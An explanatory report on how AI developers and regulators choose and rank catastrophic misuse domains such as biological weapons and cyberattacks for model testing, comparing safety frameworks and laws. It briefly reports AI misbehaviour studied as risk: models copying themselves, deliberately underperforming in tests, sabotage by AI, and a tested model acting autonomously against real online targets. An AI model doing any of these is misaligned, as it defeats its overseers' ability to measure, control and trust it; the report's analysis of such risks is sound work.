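# How AI developers should rank catastrophic misuse domains for testing

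## What developers are ranking and why they cannot test everything equally

Developers test advanced AI models before release for abilities that could help someone cause large-scale harm. They check whether a model can help with biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons (together called CBRN), with cyberattacks, and in some cases with the mass manipulation of opinion. Each of these is a misuse domain, a class of deliberate harm that a model might assist. No developer has the staff or time to test every domain to the same depth, so each one ranks them, whether or not it does so explicitly. Some domains get weeks of testing with outside specialists, while others get only a set of questions and a brief look at the score.

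### The domains and the tests

There is no standard list of domains. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, sorts malicious use into four groups: criminal uses of AI-generated content such as fraud and blackmail, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers from the US standards agency NIST, also covers radiological and nuclear weapons and sexual imagery of children and of non-consenting adults. Of these domains, the *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, covers only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons on the grounds that they are limited more by access to materials than by knowledge, though it still works with the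 US Department of Energy on nuclear risk.

The evidence differs by domain. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI in cyberattacks. They also find real cases of AI-assisted manipulation, though not yet many. The evidence on biological weapons comes mostly from tests. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices. A ranking therefore has to compare harms that are already happening with one that developers know mainly from their own tests.

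An evaluation is a test that a developer runs to inform a safety decision. It measures what a model can do, or can help a person do. NIST describes a range of evaluations. In the cheapest, the model answers a fixed set of questions and software marks the answers against a key. In the next, the model gets tools or a whole computer to work on, and in cybersecurity it may have to break into a machine that the testers set up for the purpose. In the third kind, a specialist questions the model in the role of a malicious user and grades the replies. In the most expensive, volunteers attempt a task, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare the groups.

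Anthropic ran a trial of this last kind in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet, the other had Claude without its safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that went beyond planning to laboratory work. Over eight weeks, 153 participants with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five biology tasks. Some had only the internet, while others had access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

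Trials like these are slow and expensive, but they can give a different answer from the cheaper tests. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares two results. In one study, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol as non-experts with only the internet. In the 153-person trial, AI made no significant difference to whether people completed the multistage work. Tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, may explain part of the gap. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts think tacit knowledge and uncertain biological data make AI's contribution in biology hard to measure.

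Inexpensive tests are still useful because a model that fails at one step of a harmful task, or at an easier task of the same sort, probably cannot do the whole task. Passing is weaker evidence, since a model that passes may still be unable to do the whole task. NIST therefore advises developers to start with inexpensive tests and to run more precise ones only if the first results are inconclusive or suggest a risk.

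As models improve, cheap tests become saturated and developers have to rely more on expensive ones. A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them, and by then it can't rule out dangerous capabilities either. On one set of multiple-choice virology questions, human experts averaged 22.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%. Every Claude model in the comparison beat the experts, so Anthropic now reports the score only to show a trend.

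### Uplift, threat models and thresholds

A model's danger depends on uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with the model than with the tools they already had. A model that only repeats what a search engine would find may do very well on a question set and provide no uplift, so a high score alone does not show that a model is dangerous. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers real cases of abuse, applies the same idea to harm by assessing how much more of it an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it, in speed, scale and depth.

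In the planning trial, the internet group scored 25% on Deloitte's marking scheme. The group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of about 2.5 times (63 divided by 25). The group with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, an uplift of 1.7 times.

The same model gives different amounts of uplift to a graduate student, a criminal gang and a state weapons programme, because they start with different skills and resources. Developers therefore use a threat model, a general account of who might cause a harm, how the AI model would contribute and how bad the result could be. NIST uses the term "threat profile" and asks for the malicious task, the actor, how the actor would use the model, and how that use would lead to harm. The threat model determines what the control group may use in a trial and whom the developer recruits, which matters because a trial with novices provides little evidence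 about uplift for experts.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. Anthropic set the threshold for the planning trial at an uplift of 2.8 times. Claude Opus 4 came in lower, at 2.53, but the company applied the stronger safeguards anyway because it could no longer rule out the need for them given all its evidence. The trial's own numbers seem to support that decision. The score of 63% had a margin of 13 points either way, so the uplift could have been anywhere from 2 to 3 times, either below or above the threshold. Bengio and colleagues point out that people outside the company have no established way to check such a decision before release.

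### Why the effort runs short

Specialists are the scarcest resource. Knowledge of how a model might help with a chemical or biological weapon is often closely guarded, and NIST warns that developers may lack both the expertise and access to people who have it. Anthropic brought in outside organisations, including Deloitte, SecureBio and Signature Science, to build or grade its biological tests. Realistic tests also take more work, because nobody can ethically test whether a model helps to build a weapon by building one. Specialists have to design safe stand-ins that require the same skills.

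Time also limits how much developers can test. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and had listed six later models by the following February, an average of one every six or seven weeks. The laboratory work in the 153-person trial took eight weeks, not counting analysis. A developer that insisted on such a trial for each model in each domain could not keep up with its own releases. It could release models more slowly, but it would risk losing customers to a less cautious rival, a pressure that Bengio and colleagues count among the market failures in AI safety.

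Anthropic argues that concentrating on a few risks is a better policy in its own right, because the extra focus produces sturdier safeguards and analyses than "spreading ourselves thin trying to analyze a much larger number", and some of these carry over to other risks. That is plausible, but it makes the choice of risks very important. Anthropic's criteria for that choice begin with a combination of high potential damage and high likelihood.

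### Expected harm

The usual way to combine damage and likelihood is to calculate expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm's probability times its size. Anthropic sometimes estimates expected harm roughly and sometimes reasons about it informally.

An example with invented numbers shows the main difficulty. Suppose that each year domain A has a 1-in-10,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people, and domain B has a 1-in-10 chance of an attack that kills a thousand.

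- Domain A: 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 expected deaths a year
- Domain B: 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 expected deaths a year

The two domains tie at 100 expected deaths each. If both probabilities were too low by 0.001, the corrected estimate for Domain A would be 0.0011 × 1,000,000, or 1,100 expected deaths, which is eleven times the original. The estimate for Domain B would be 0.101 × 1,000, or 101, an increase of only 1%.

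Doubling the probability of an attack in either domain doubles that domain's expected toll, but past records give a better estimate of the probability for domain B. Attacks in domain B happen about once a decade, and a few decades of records will show roughly that. Domain A has no recorded attacks, which is not enough to tell whether the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. Fifty years without an attack is what we would expect at 1 in 10,000, but it is also more likely than not at 1 in 100 (0.99 to the fiftieth power is about 0.61), which would make the expected toll in domain A 10,000 deaths a year.

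Real estimates behave the same way. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) considered only biological attacks by individuals or very small groups, and estimated 2,000 expected deaths a year at present. If AI systems crossed two specified capability thresholds and nobody added safeguards, the estimate rose to 14,000, with a 90% range from 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject specialists and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work and gave their own estimates for the same case. Their median was 8,000, with a range from 550 to 250,000. Anyone ranking this risk against another could place it well above or well below the other and stay within the range.

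Deaths are also only one measure of harm. Righetti treats 12,000 additional expected deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion, or a little over $8 million per death. Comparing an epidemic with a wave of cyberattacks requires some exchange rate like this between deaths and dollars. It is hard to see what the rate would be for manipulating an electorate.

### Three different questions

When people argue about priorities, they often conflate three questions: which domain is the most dangerous, where AI adds the most to the danger, and where another test would change a decision.

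A harm can be very severe even when AI can contribute little to it. Nuclear weapons are among the worst threats, but a model cannot supply fissile material or a factory. CSIS describes the problem using ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which an actor could cause a given harm, and the ladder is everything that helps the actor reach it, including AI. The gate's height measures how hard the harm is to cause, not how severe it would be. On this account, AI is closing the distance fastest in cybersecurity, where the whole operation happens on computers and training favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding.

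Whether another test is worth running is a separate question from how dangerous the domain is. Anthropic requires its stronger safeguards for any model with general capabilities similar to or greater than those of Claude Opus 4. It therefore did not repeat the planning trial on Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026. It keeps such trials for models below the frontier, where the level of safeguards is still undecided. Biology may well be the most dangerous domain, but another such trial on the best model would not change its safeguards. A test for a higher threshold, such as help with novel weapons, could be very valuable.

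The nearest precedent for this problem is terrorism risk assessment. Governments and scholars also had to compare rare, deliberate harms using few past cases. They borrowed methods from engineering, such as event trees, which split an attack into successive uncertain steps. Specialists have argued at length over whether such methods suit terrorism. Righetti, who reviews that literature, notes that analysts with similar models of nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions.

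Anthropic ranks biology first and, within biology, prioritizes threats with pandemic potential. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August 2026 risk report, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds it odd that cyber risks are still outside Anthropic's core threat models. He thinks that in practice a developer has to deal with them even if they are not catastrophic enough alone. Others would spread testing across domains because they think no ranking is reliable enough to justify neglecting one.

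People disagree about whether anybody can calculate a usable probability for an attack with almost no precedent, and whether a fixed ranking can stay valid when attackers watch what defenders do and choose accordingly. Developers turn to specialists where data run out, but it is unclear whether these experts can settle the order or only record the disagreement. People also dispute how much AI adds to the danger in each domain, as opposed to how well it scores on tests. Even those who agree on which risk is largest may disagree on whether it should get the most testing.

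## How developers and regulators choose domains today

Most large AI developers now publish a safety framework, a document that names the catastrophic risks the company tests for and the safeguards it will add if a model becomes dangerous enough. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve of these frameworks, including those from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. For each misuse domain in its framework, a company usually sets a capability threshold, tests its models regularly and describes its safeguards in advance. A company may still work on a domain that it leaves out, but outsiders then have fewer commitments to hold it to.

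### Anthropic's criteria

Anthropic set out how it chooses in an appendix to its February 2026 risk report. It starts from the combination of high damage and high likelihood, and then adds three further considerations:

- AI must have a clear role in creating the risk, beyond what other technologies and background conditions already create.
- The threat must survive a comparison with history. Anthropic gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern.
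- Some additional factors count, such as whether work on one threat would prepare the company for others. Anthropic also asks how hard it is to get early warning of a threat and respond in time. The harder that is, the more it favours prevention.

Anthropic used these criteria to choose four priority threat models: known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, novel chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI models, and automated research that dangerously speeds up technical progress. Only the first two are misuse domains.

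In its entry on sabotage, for example, Anthropic prioritizes forms of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of some other global catastrophe by half or more. If sabotage raised the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 3%, the added risk would be half the original, so Anthropic would treat the expected harm from sabotage as about half that of the catastrophe itself. Anthropic adds that early work on sabotage will give it practice with problems it expects to meet later, which is one of the additional factors.

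Biological attacks have been rare, so a developer that looked only at the historical record would rank them low. They qualify under the exception for cases where AI changes the historical pattern. Anthropic's choice of biology therefore depends heavily on evidence about what AI adds.

Cyberattacks, by contrast, are common, and AI already plays a part in them. But few have killed anyone, and attackers who use a company's model leave traces that the company can look for, as Anthropic's threat intelligence team does. The appendix mentions cyberattacks only in connection with that team's work and does not assess them against the criteria, so readers can only infer why they are not among the four domains.

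The size of harm Anthropic has in mind probably explains much of it. The company reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A cyberattack that cost a country several billion dollars would be a disaster, but it would not obviously meet that description.

### OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind

OpenAI uses a checklist. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a risk has to meet five requirements before the company formally tracks it:

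- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path by which a model would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- **Net new:** without advanced AI, the same people could not cause the same harm at that scale or cost.
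- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

A risk that fails any one of these criteria stays off the list, however clearly it meets the others. Under Anthropic's criteria, by contrast, a very large potential harm can make up for a fairly low likelihood.

In April 2025, three areas met all five of OpenAI's requirements: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI calls these tracked categories, and each has a High and a Critical capability level. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

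OpenAI also has research categories for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the requirements. It studies these without making the same commitments about them. They include nuclear and radiological weapons and several abilities related to loss of control, such as a model copying itself or deliberately underperforming in tests.

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, also tracked persuasion. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025 and now handles it through rules on how people may use its products and investigations of abuse. Persuasion fits the checklist badly because its effects usually build up slowly, people can sometimes reverse them, and it is hard to design a test that would predict harm to a whole society.

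The "net new" requirement needs a baseline. OpenAI's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons use the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the year matters because if a developer compared each new model with what was on the market a month earlier, every step could look small, even if the steps together had made an attack much easier.

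Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, has almost the same checklist but doesn't require a risk to be measurable. It covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, so the two companies ended up with the same misuse domains.

In its Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.1 appeared in April 2026), Google DeepMind analyses the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm. It then identifies the minimum abilities a model would need for each path and uses them as thresholds. Version 3.0, from September 2025, covered all four types of CBRN weapon and cyberattacks, and added harmful manipulation, meaning the misuse of a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

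OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached opposite conclusions about manipulation within a few months of each other. They probably didn't disagree much about the facts. Google DeepMind required only a credible path to severe harm, while OpenAI also required the harm to be measurable and either sudden or beyond repair. Google DeepMind's method has its own weakness, since it lists paths to harm without ranking them by how much testing they should get.

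### How Anthropic's list narrowed

Anthropic's scaling policy, its version of a safety framework, used to cover more weapons. According to the version history on its website, in October 2024 Anthropic was designing its stronger safeguards with all four types of CBRN weapon in mind. That version also listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate, but set no threshold for it. In March 2025 Anthropic added a second CBRN threshold, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme.

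Version 3.0 (February 2026) was a complete rewrite, and its weapons thresholds mention only chemical and biological weapons. Its entry in the version history does not mention the removal of radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained in its risk report that month that it left them out because of access to materials.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds, two of which concern weapons. A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. It crosses the threshold for novel weapons if it lets a group with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.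 Anthropic has in mind weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19.

Anthropic revised the novel-weapons threshold in May 2026, saying the new wording better matched the threat it was concerned about. Mowshowitz accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that scenario. A developer can therefore narrow its attention within a domain as well as drop a domain entirely, and the narrowing is easier to miss because the domain stays on the list.

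Mowshowitz also doubts that developers will apply their thresholds literally. He expects a company to change or work around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obviously risky model even if it is technically below the threshold. If he is right, the published lists are only a rough guide to what developers will do.

The narrowing is also limited to Anthropic's scaling policy. California requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and Anthropic's framework covers cyber offence and all four types of CBRN weapon, with capability tiers for each category of risk. Anthropic therefore assesses cyber and nuclear risks for legal purposes, although its scaling policy leaves them out. The policy allows for this, because Anthropic wants to keep it focused on the risks it prioritizes most and deals with any wider legal requirements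 elsewhere.

### Cyber risk without a cyber threshold

Cyber capabilities have affected Anthropic's recent releases more than anything in its scaling policy, which has no cyber threshold. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card (a safety document) without making the model generally available. Anthropic gave access only to partners, for defensive security work. A summary of the card by hugobowne attributes this decision to the model's cyber capabilities, not to any requirement of the scaling policy.

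In June 2026 Anthropic released a successor in two versions. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the widely available version, Fable 5, would pass certain requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model instead of answering them. Anthropic limited the other version, Mythos 5, to invited users.

The company's second risk report followed in August. A security blog's commentary on it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the 186-page document has no chapter, risk rating or threshold for offensive cyber, but describes cyber as the largest driver of change in the report.

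The best example comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which in late July ran one challenge 122 times on several models with internet access. In ten runs, a model acted on its own against real targets online. Nearly all of these actions came from Mythos 5, which the institute was testing without the model's normal safeguards. Mainly because of this finding about cyber capabilities, Anthropic raised its formal rating for a different risk, misaligned AI, from "very low" to "low". Misaligned AI is AI that acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic raised the rating even though it thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low".

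Anthropic also groups cyber with biology in its defences against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to the same commentary, Anthropic counts such an attempt as successful if the rival collects enough transcripts and its model improves on high-risk tests of coding, cyber offence and biology.

OpenAI faced a similar problem that same summer, but it already had a cyber threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that, based on internal tests and expert judgement, it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release for this reason. OpenAI then said that it would at first limit the model's most advanced cybersecurity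 abilities to a group of testers.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described it as the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework required safeguards at this level even for internal use, and the company paused noncompliant internal work until it met the requirements.

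OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted access and added safeguards, although Anthropic had no threshold requiring it to do so. Outsiders can check only OpenAI's conduct against a rule published beforehand. Anthropic acted under its stated freedom to take measures that its scaling policy does not require, so it could presumably lift the restrictions later without breaching the policy.

### Whether biology comes first in practice

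Developers differ in how much they prioritize biology, though people who argue about priorities often assume that developers put it first. Anthropic's formal policy does so among misuse domains. Chemical and biological weapons account for two of its four thresholds, and no other misuse domain has one. OpenAI tracks cybersecurity on the same terms as biological and chemical weapons, and Google DeepMind sets thresholds for both.

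The documents that accompany new models also differ in which risks they emphasize. The GPT-6 Astra card opens with the seven points about the model's safety that OpenAI considers most important. The first is about cybersecurity, and none mentions biology. Anthropic's February risk report has 24 pages on chemical and biological weapons and none on cyberattacks as a separate threat. Its longest analysis, at 45 pages, covers sabotage by AI models, a risk that involves no human attacker. Page counts are a crude measure of emphasis, since some risks take longer to explain than others.

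Counting the tests in each domain would be misleading, because a question set and a trial lasting weeks would each count as one test, and much of the important work in biology is slow and expensive. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos 5.1, found that the company's case rested mostly on exercises in which experts and non-experts worked with the model. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the novel-weapons threshold because it failed to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. The newest automated test for that threshold that MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026.

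Software can run and score many cybersecurity tests because it can check whether a model broke into a practice system. Developers can therefore add such tests cheaply. If a system card lists ten cyber tests and five biological ones, the biological tests may still have cost far more.

The reports also vary in how much they disclose about each test, and without details of the methods, readers cannot tell a substantial test from a quick one. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses a reporting standard called STREAM to check what three of the more detailed reports from spring 2025 include and omit about their methods. The three reports cover OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

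Developers do not appear to publish staff time or spending by domain, so their decisions are the best public evidence of how they rank domains. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI held back abilities or whole models because of cyber risk, and Anthropic blocked requests about both biology and cybersecurity in the same release. These decisions suggest that biology and cybersecurity now have roughly equal weight when a company decides what to release, even if its formal policy ranks them differently.

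A high formal priority also does not guarantee that the safeguards work. The commentary on the August risk report describes a failure in Anthropic's protections against biological misuse, the domain the company ranks first, that went unnoticed for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Traffic from the outside contractors who rate the model's answers ran without the filters that block dangerous biological content. About 50,000 people had access, and they had about 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

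### What laws and codes list

Governments have begun to write their own lists. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It names four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Developers must also look for other risks that their particular models might create.

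California's SB 53, also from 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model contributes materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon; engaging, without meaningful human oversight, in a cyberattack or in conduct that would amount to a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

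SB 53 treats weapons and cyberattacks differently. It covers a model that gives a person expert help with a biological weapon, but it does not appear to cover a model that gives a hacker expert help with a cyberattack if the hacker stays in charge throughout, because a human is overseeing the conduct. A developer that tested only what SB 53 describes could therefore concentrate on autonomous cyberattacks and neglect the help a model gives to human hackers. The law does not mention manipulation.

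In June 2026, Anthropic published *Advanced AI Framework*, a proposal for what governments should require of AI developers (Anthropic, 2026). It covers biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up or worsen the other three. Anthropic chose these because it considers the potential harm severe, hard to reverse, and plausibly within reach of advanced AI in the near term. Developers would have to test their models for each of the four, publish a summary of the results, and report on their overall risk at least every six months.

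The table compares how these lists and Anthropic's own two frameworks treat the misuse domains.

| List | Biological | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Cyber | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only without meaningful human oversight | No |
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
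| Anthropic's framework for SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's scaling policy, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Biological weapons are the only domain on every list. This is some support for treating them as a priority, although none of the lists ranks its entries.

Anthropic's proposal and its scaling policy are only weeks apart, but the proposal includes cyber and omits chemical weapons, while the policy does the reverse. Different definitions of catastrophe may explain the difference on cyber. In the proposal, Anthropic recommends a definition in line with the one in SB 53, which a large cyberattack could meet quite easily. The scaling policy is about threats to civilization as a whole, and fewer cyberattacks would qualify. The definitions do not explain why the proposal omits chemical weapons, since its lower threshold should cover more chemical attacks.

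OpenAI's threshold for economic damage is hundreds of billions of dollars, more than a hundred times the $1 billion in California's SB 53. A domain whose worst likely incident would cost $20 billion would meet SB 53's threshold but not OpenAI's, even if everyone agreed on the probability and size of the harm. Some disagreements about which domains belong on a list are therefore disagreements about how severe an event must be to count.

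### How outsiders grade the frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

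Two of the gaps they found in nearly all the frameworks directly affect how companies choose domains. Developers generally did not quantify how much risk they would accept. Without such a figure, a company cannot show that a domain it left out poses too little risk to deserve attention. Developers also had no systematic way to look for unidentified risks, so their lists mostly contained threats people were already discussing.

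One of the grading criteria is whether a company justifies the risks that it excludes. The grades predate Anthropic's rewrite of its scaling policy in February 2026. Since then, Anthropic has explained why it leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, but the appendix on its criteria contains no comparable explanation for cyberattacks. Anthropic could assess cyberattacks against its own criteria, as it did for sabotage, and publish the result.

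## The case for testing biology first

Most of the published case for putting biology first comes from Anthropic. The company makes it in its February 2026 risk report and in an essay, *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes it at greater length in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). The argument is that pandemics are among the worst catastrophes on record, and lack of skill is a large part of what stops people from starting one deliberately. A sufficiently capable model could supply that skill. Defences against a spreading disease are slow to take effect, and an attack may come without warning, so even a small rise in the probability of one would matter a great deal.

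### How bad a pandemic would be

To show how severe a biological attack could be, Anthropic points to natural disease. It cites estimates that the 1918 influenza pandemic killed 2% of the world's population and the Black Death 30% of Europe's. For COVID-19 it collects several estimates of the cost:

- The United Nations forecast in mid-2020 that the world would lose nearly $8.5 trillion of output in 2020 and 2021.
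- The International Monetary Fund forecast in October 2020 that the loss would reach $28 trillion by 2025.
- Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) use a later IMF figure of $13.8 trillion by 2024. They also cite 7 to 13 million excess deaths, and a further $10 trillion to $17 trillion in future productivity and earnings lost to disrupted schooling.
- The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, put the total harm to the United States alone at about $16 trillion, with a range from $10 trillion to $22 trillion.

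These figures measure different things. The US total is comparable to the world totals because it includes the value of lives and health as well as lost output. The UN and the IMF made their forecasts in the pandemic's first year, and the IMF's later figure is about half its earlier one, though it covers a slightly shorter period. Even the lowest figure is far above OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which is hundreds of billions of dollars.

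When losses are this large, even a small increase in their probability matters. If another such pandemic cost $13.8 trillion, an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of one each year would add $1.38 billion to the expected annual loss. Anthropic concludes that even a "relatively modest (but nontrivial)" increase in the risk from AI should be a high priority.

COVID-19 shows how much harm a pandemic can do, but not that an attacker could cause one. Anthropic acknowledges that past chemical and biological attacks have been rare, with limited casualties. A deliberate outbreak might die out early, or it might be worse than any natural one, which is why Anthropic has a separate threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic also notes that not all the damage would be due to AI.

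### Skill as the main barrier

In its 2025 essay, Anthropic argues that progress elsewhere in biotechnology may have lowered some of the material barriers that used to act as a "passive" defence. Know-how, which a model can provide, then makes up more of the remaining barrier. Unlike a search engine, which returns many contradictory documents, a model can pick out the reliable ones and help when something goes wrong. Amodei compares this to technical support for a computer problem, except that it would probably last for weeks or months.

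Amodei worries most about who would gain the ability to carry out a biological attack. People who have it today tend to be highly trained, with good careers and a lot to lose, so very few of them want to use it. The people who do want to kill at random usually lack the training and discipline. Amodei thinks this mismatch has protected everyone so far, and that a model able to guide an average person through the whole process would end that protection.

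Other developers share the concern. In *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, compared its members' thresholds for biology. Nearly all were versions of the same criterion, which is whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat.

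The Forum adds that information alone may not be enough, because an attacker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. It therefore treats the threshold mainly as a reason to assess further or add safeguards. Specialists also disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters, but *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) warns developers not to rely on a lack of it to stop attackers.

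For novel weapons, Anthropic worries instead about programmes that already have money and trained staff, and that could use a model as they would a team of world-class experts. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such programmes already have basic skills, so a model would help them only by offering something their own specialists could not.

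Amodei thinks the best objection to his view is that few people may want this kind of help. A biological attack would take months of patience, might infect the attacker and would be hard to aim at particular people, so it may not appeal to the disturbed individuals who would gain most from a model. He replies that motives change, that ideological terrorists are often willing to put in a great deal of time and effort, and that the motive only has to occur once. This is a good reason not to treat the risk as zero, but it doesn't show how large the risk is. Amodei would bet against an immediate attack once one becomes widely possible. He expects the danger to build up over several years and across millions of potential users.

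### Defence and warning

A contagious disease spreads without further effort from the attacker, while defenders have to detect it and then organise vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. Amodei therefore expects much of the damage to come before any response takes effect. Researchers led by Jaspreet Pannu at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security similarly say there may be little opportunity to stop such harms once they have begun (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024, *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*).

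Anthropic contrasts this with cybersecurity, where it thinks people can build robust defences. Amodei is a little more cautious and sees "at least some hope" that cyber defence could keep up with attack. He wrote that in January 2026, before Anthropic and OpenAI held back models because of their cyber abilities. The contrast may be weaker now.

Biological defences could also improve. Amodei wants more work on early detection, air purification, faster vaccines and protective equipment, and he accepts that new technology could eventually favour the defender. He also supports mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, alongside safeguards on AI models. The claim that defences are weak therefore applies to the present and the next few years, and developers should expect to revisit it.

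Cyberattacks happen all the time, and defenders can learn from the small ones. Catastrophic biological attacks have no similar history of smaller attacks to learn from, and Anthropic says this makes it hard to see them coming and adjust.

Anthropic's own account of how an attack would develop weakens this argument somewhat. The company expects a non-expert to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, so it treats brief failures of its safeguards as less worrying. But a long project also gives other people more time to notice it. *Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk* (Ben_N, 2026), a forum post by a self-described outsider, makes the general point that society has room to act if a dangerous process takes weeks and needs visible inputs.

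Developers sometimes see signs of biological misuse. In September 2026, Anthropic listed it among seven kinds of activity it had disrupted since the previous December. Fox Business reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* that the company had banned accounts in five cases, all involving researchers doing advanced work that could help with weapons.

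Such signs are hard to read because, as Anthropic points out, sophisticated actors can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. A developer also cannot monitor people who download a model and run it on their own computers. The world probably will not get a series of small biological attacks to learn from, but someone might be able to detect the preparations for a large one.

### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

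Much of this argument also applies to chemical weapons. They require specialised knowledge, and Anthropic considers them hard to defend against too. Ben_N, who admits to knowing little about them, thinks the points where authorities could intervene look similar in both domains.

Biological and chemical weapons differ mainly in scale. A chemical weapon does not reproduce, so Anthropic thinks an attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give the authorities chances to detect the campaign first. Anthropic therefore puts biological threats with pandemic potential first for now. This may also explain why its June 2026 proposal to governments leaves out chemical weapons.

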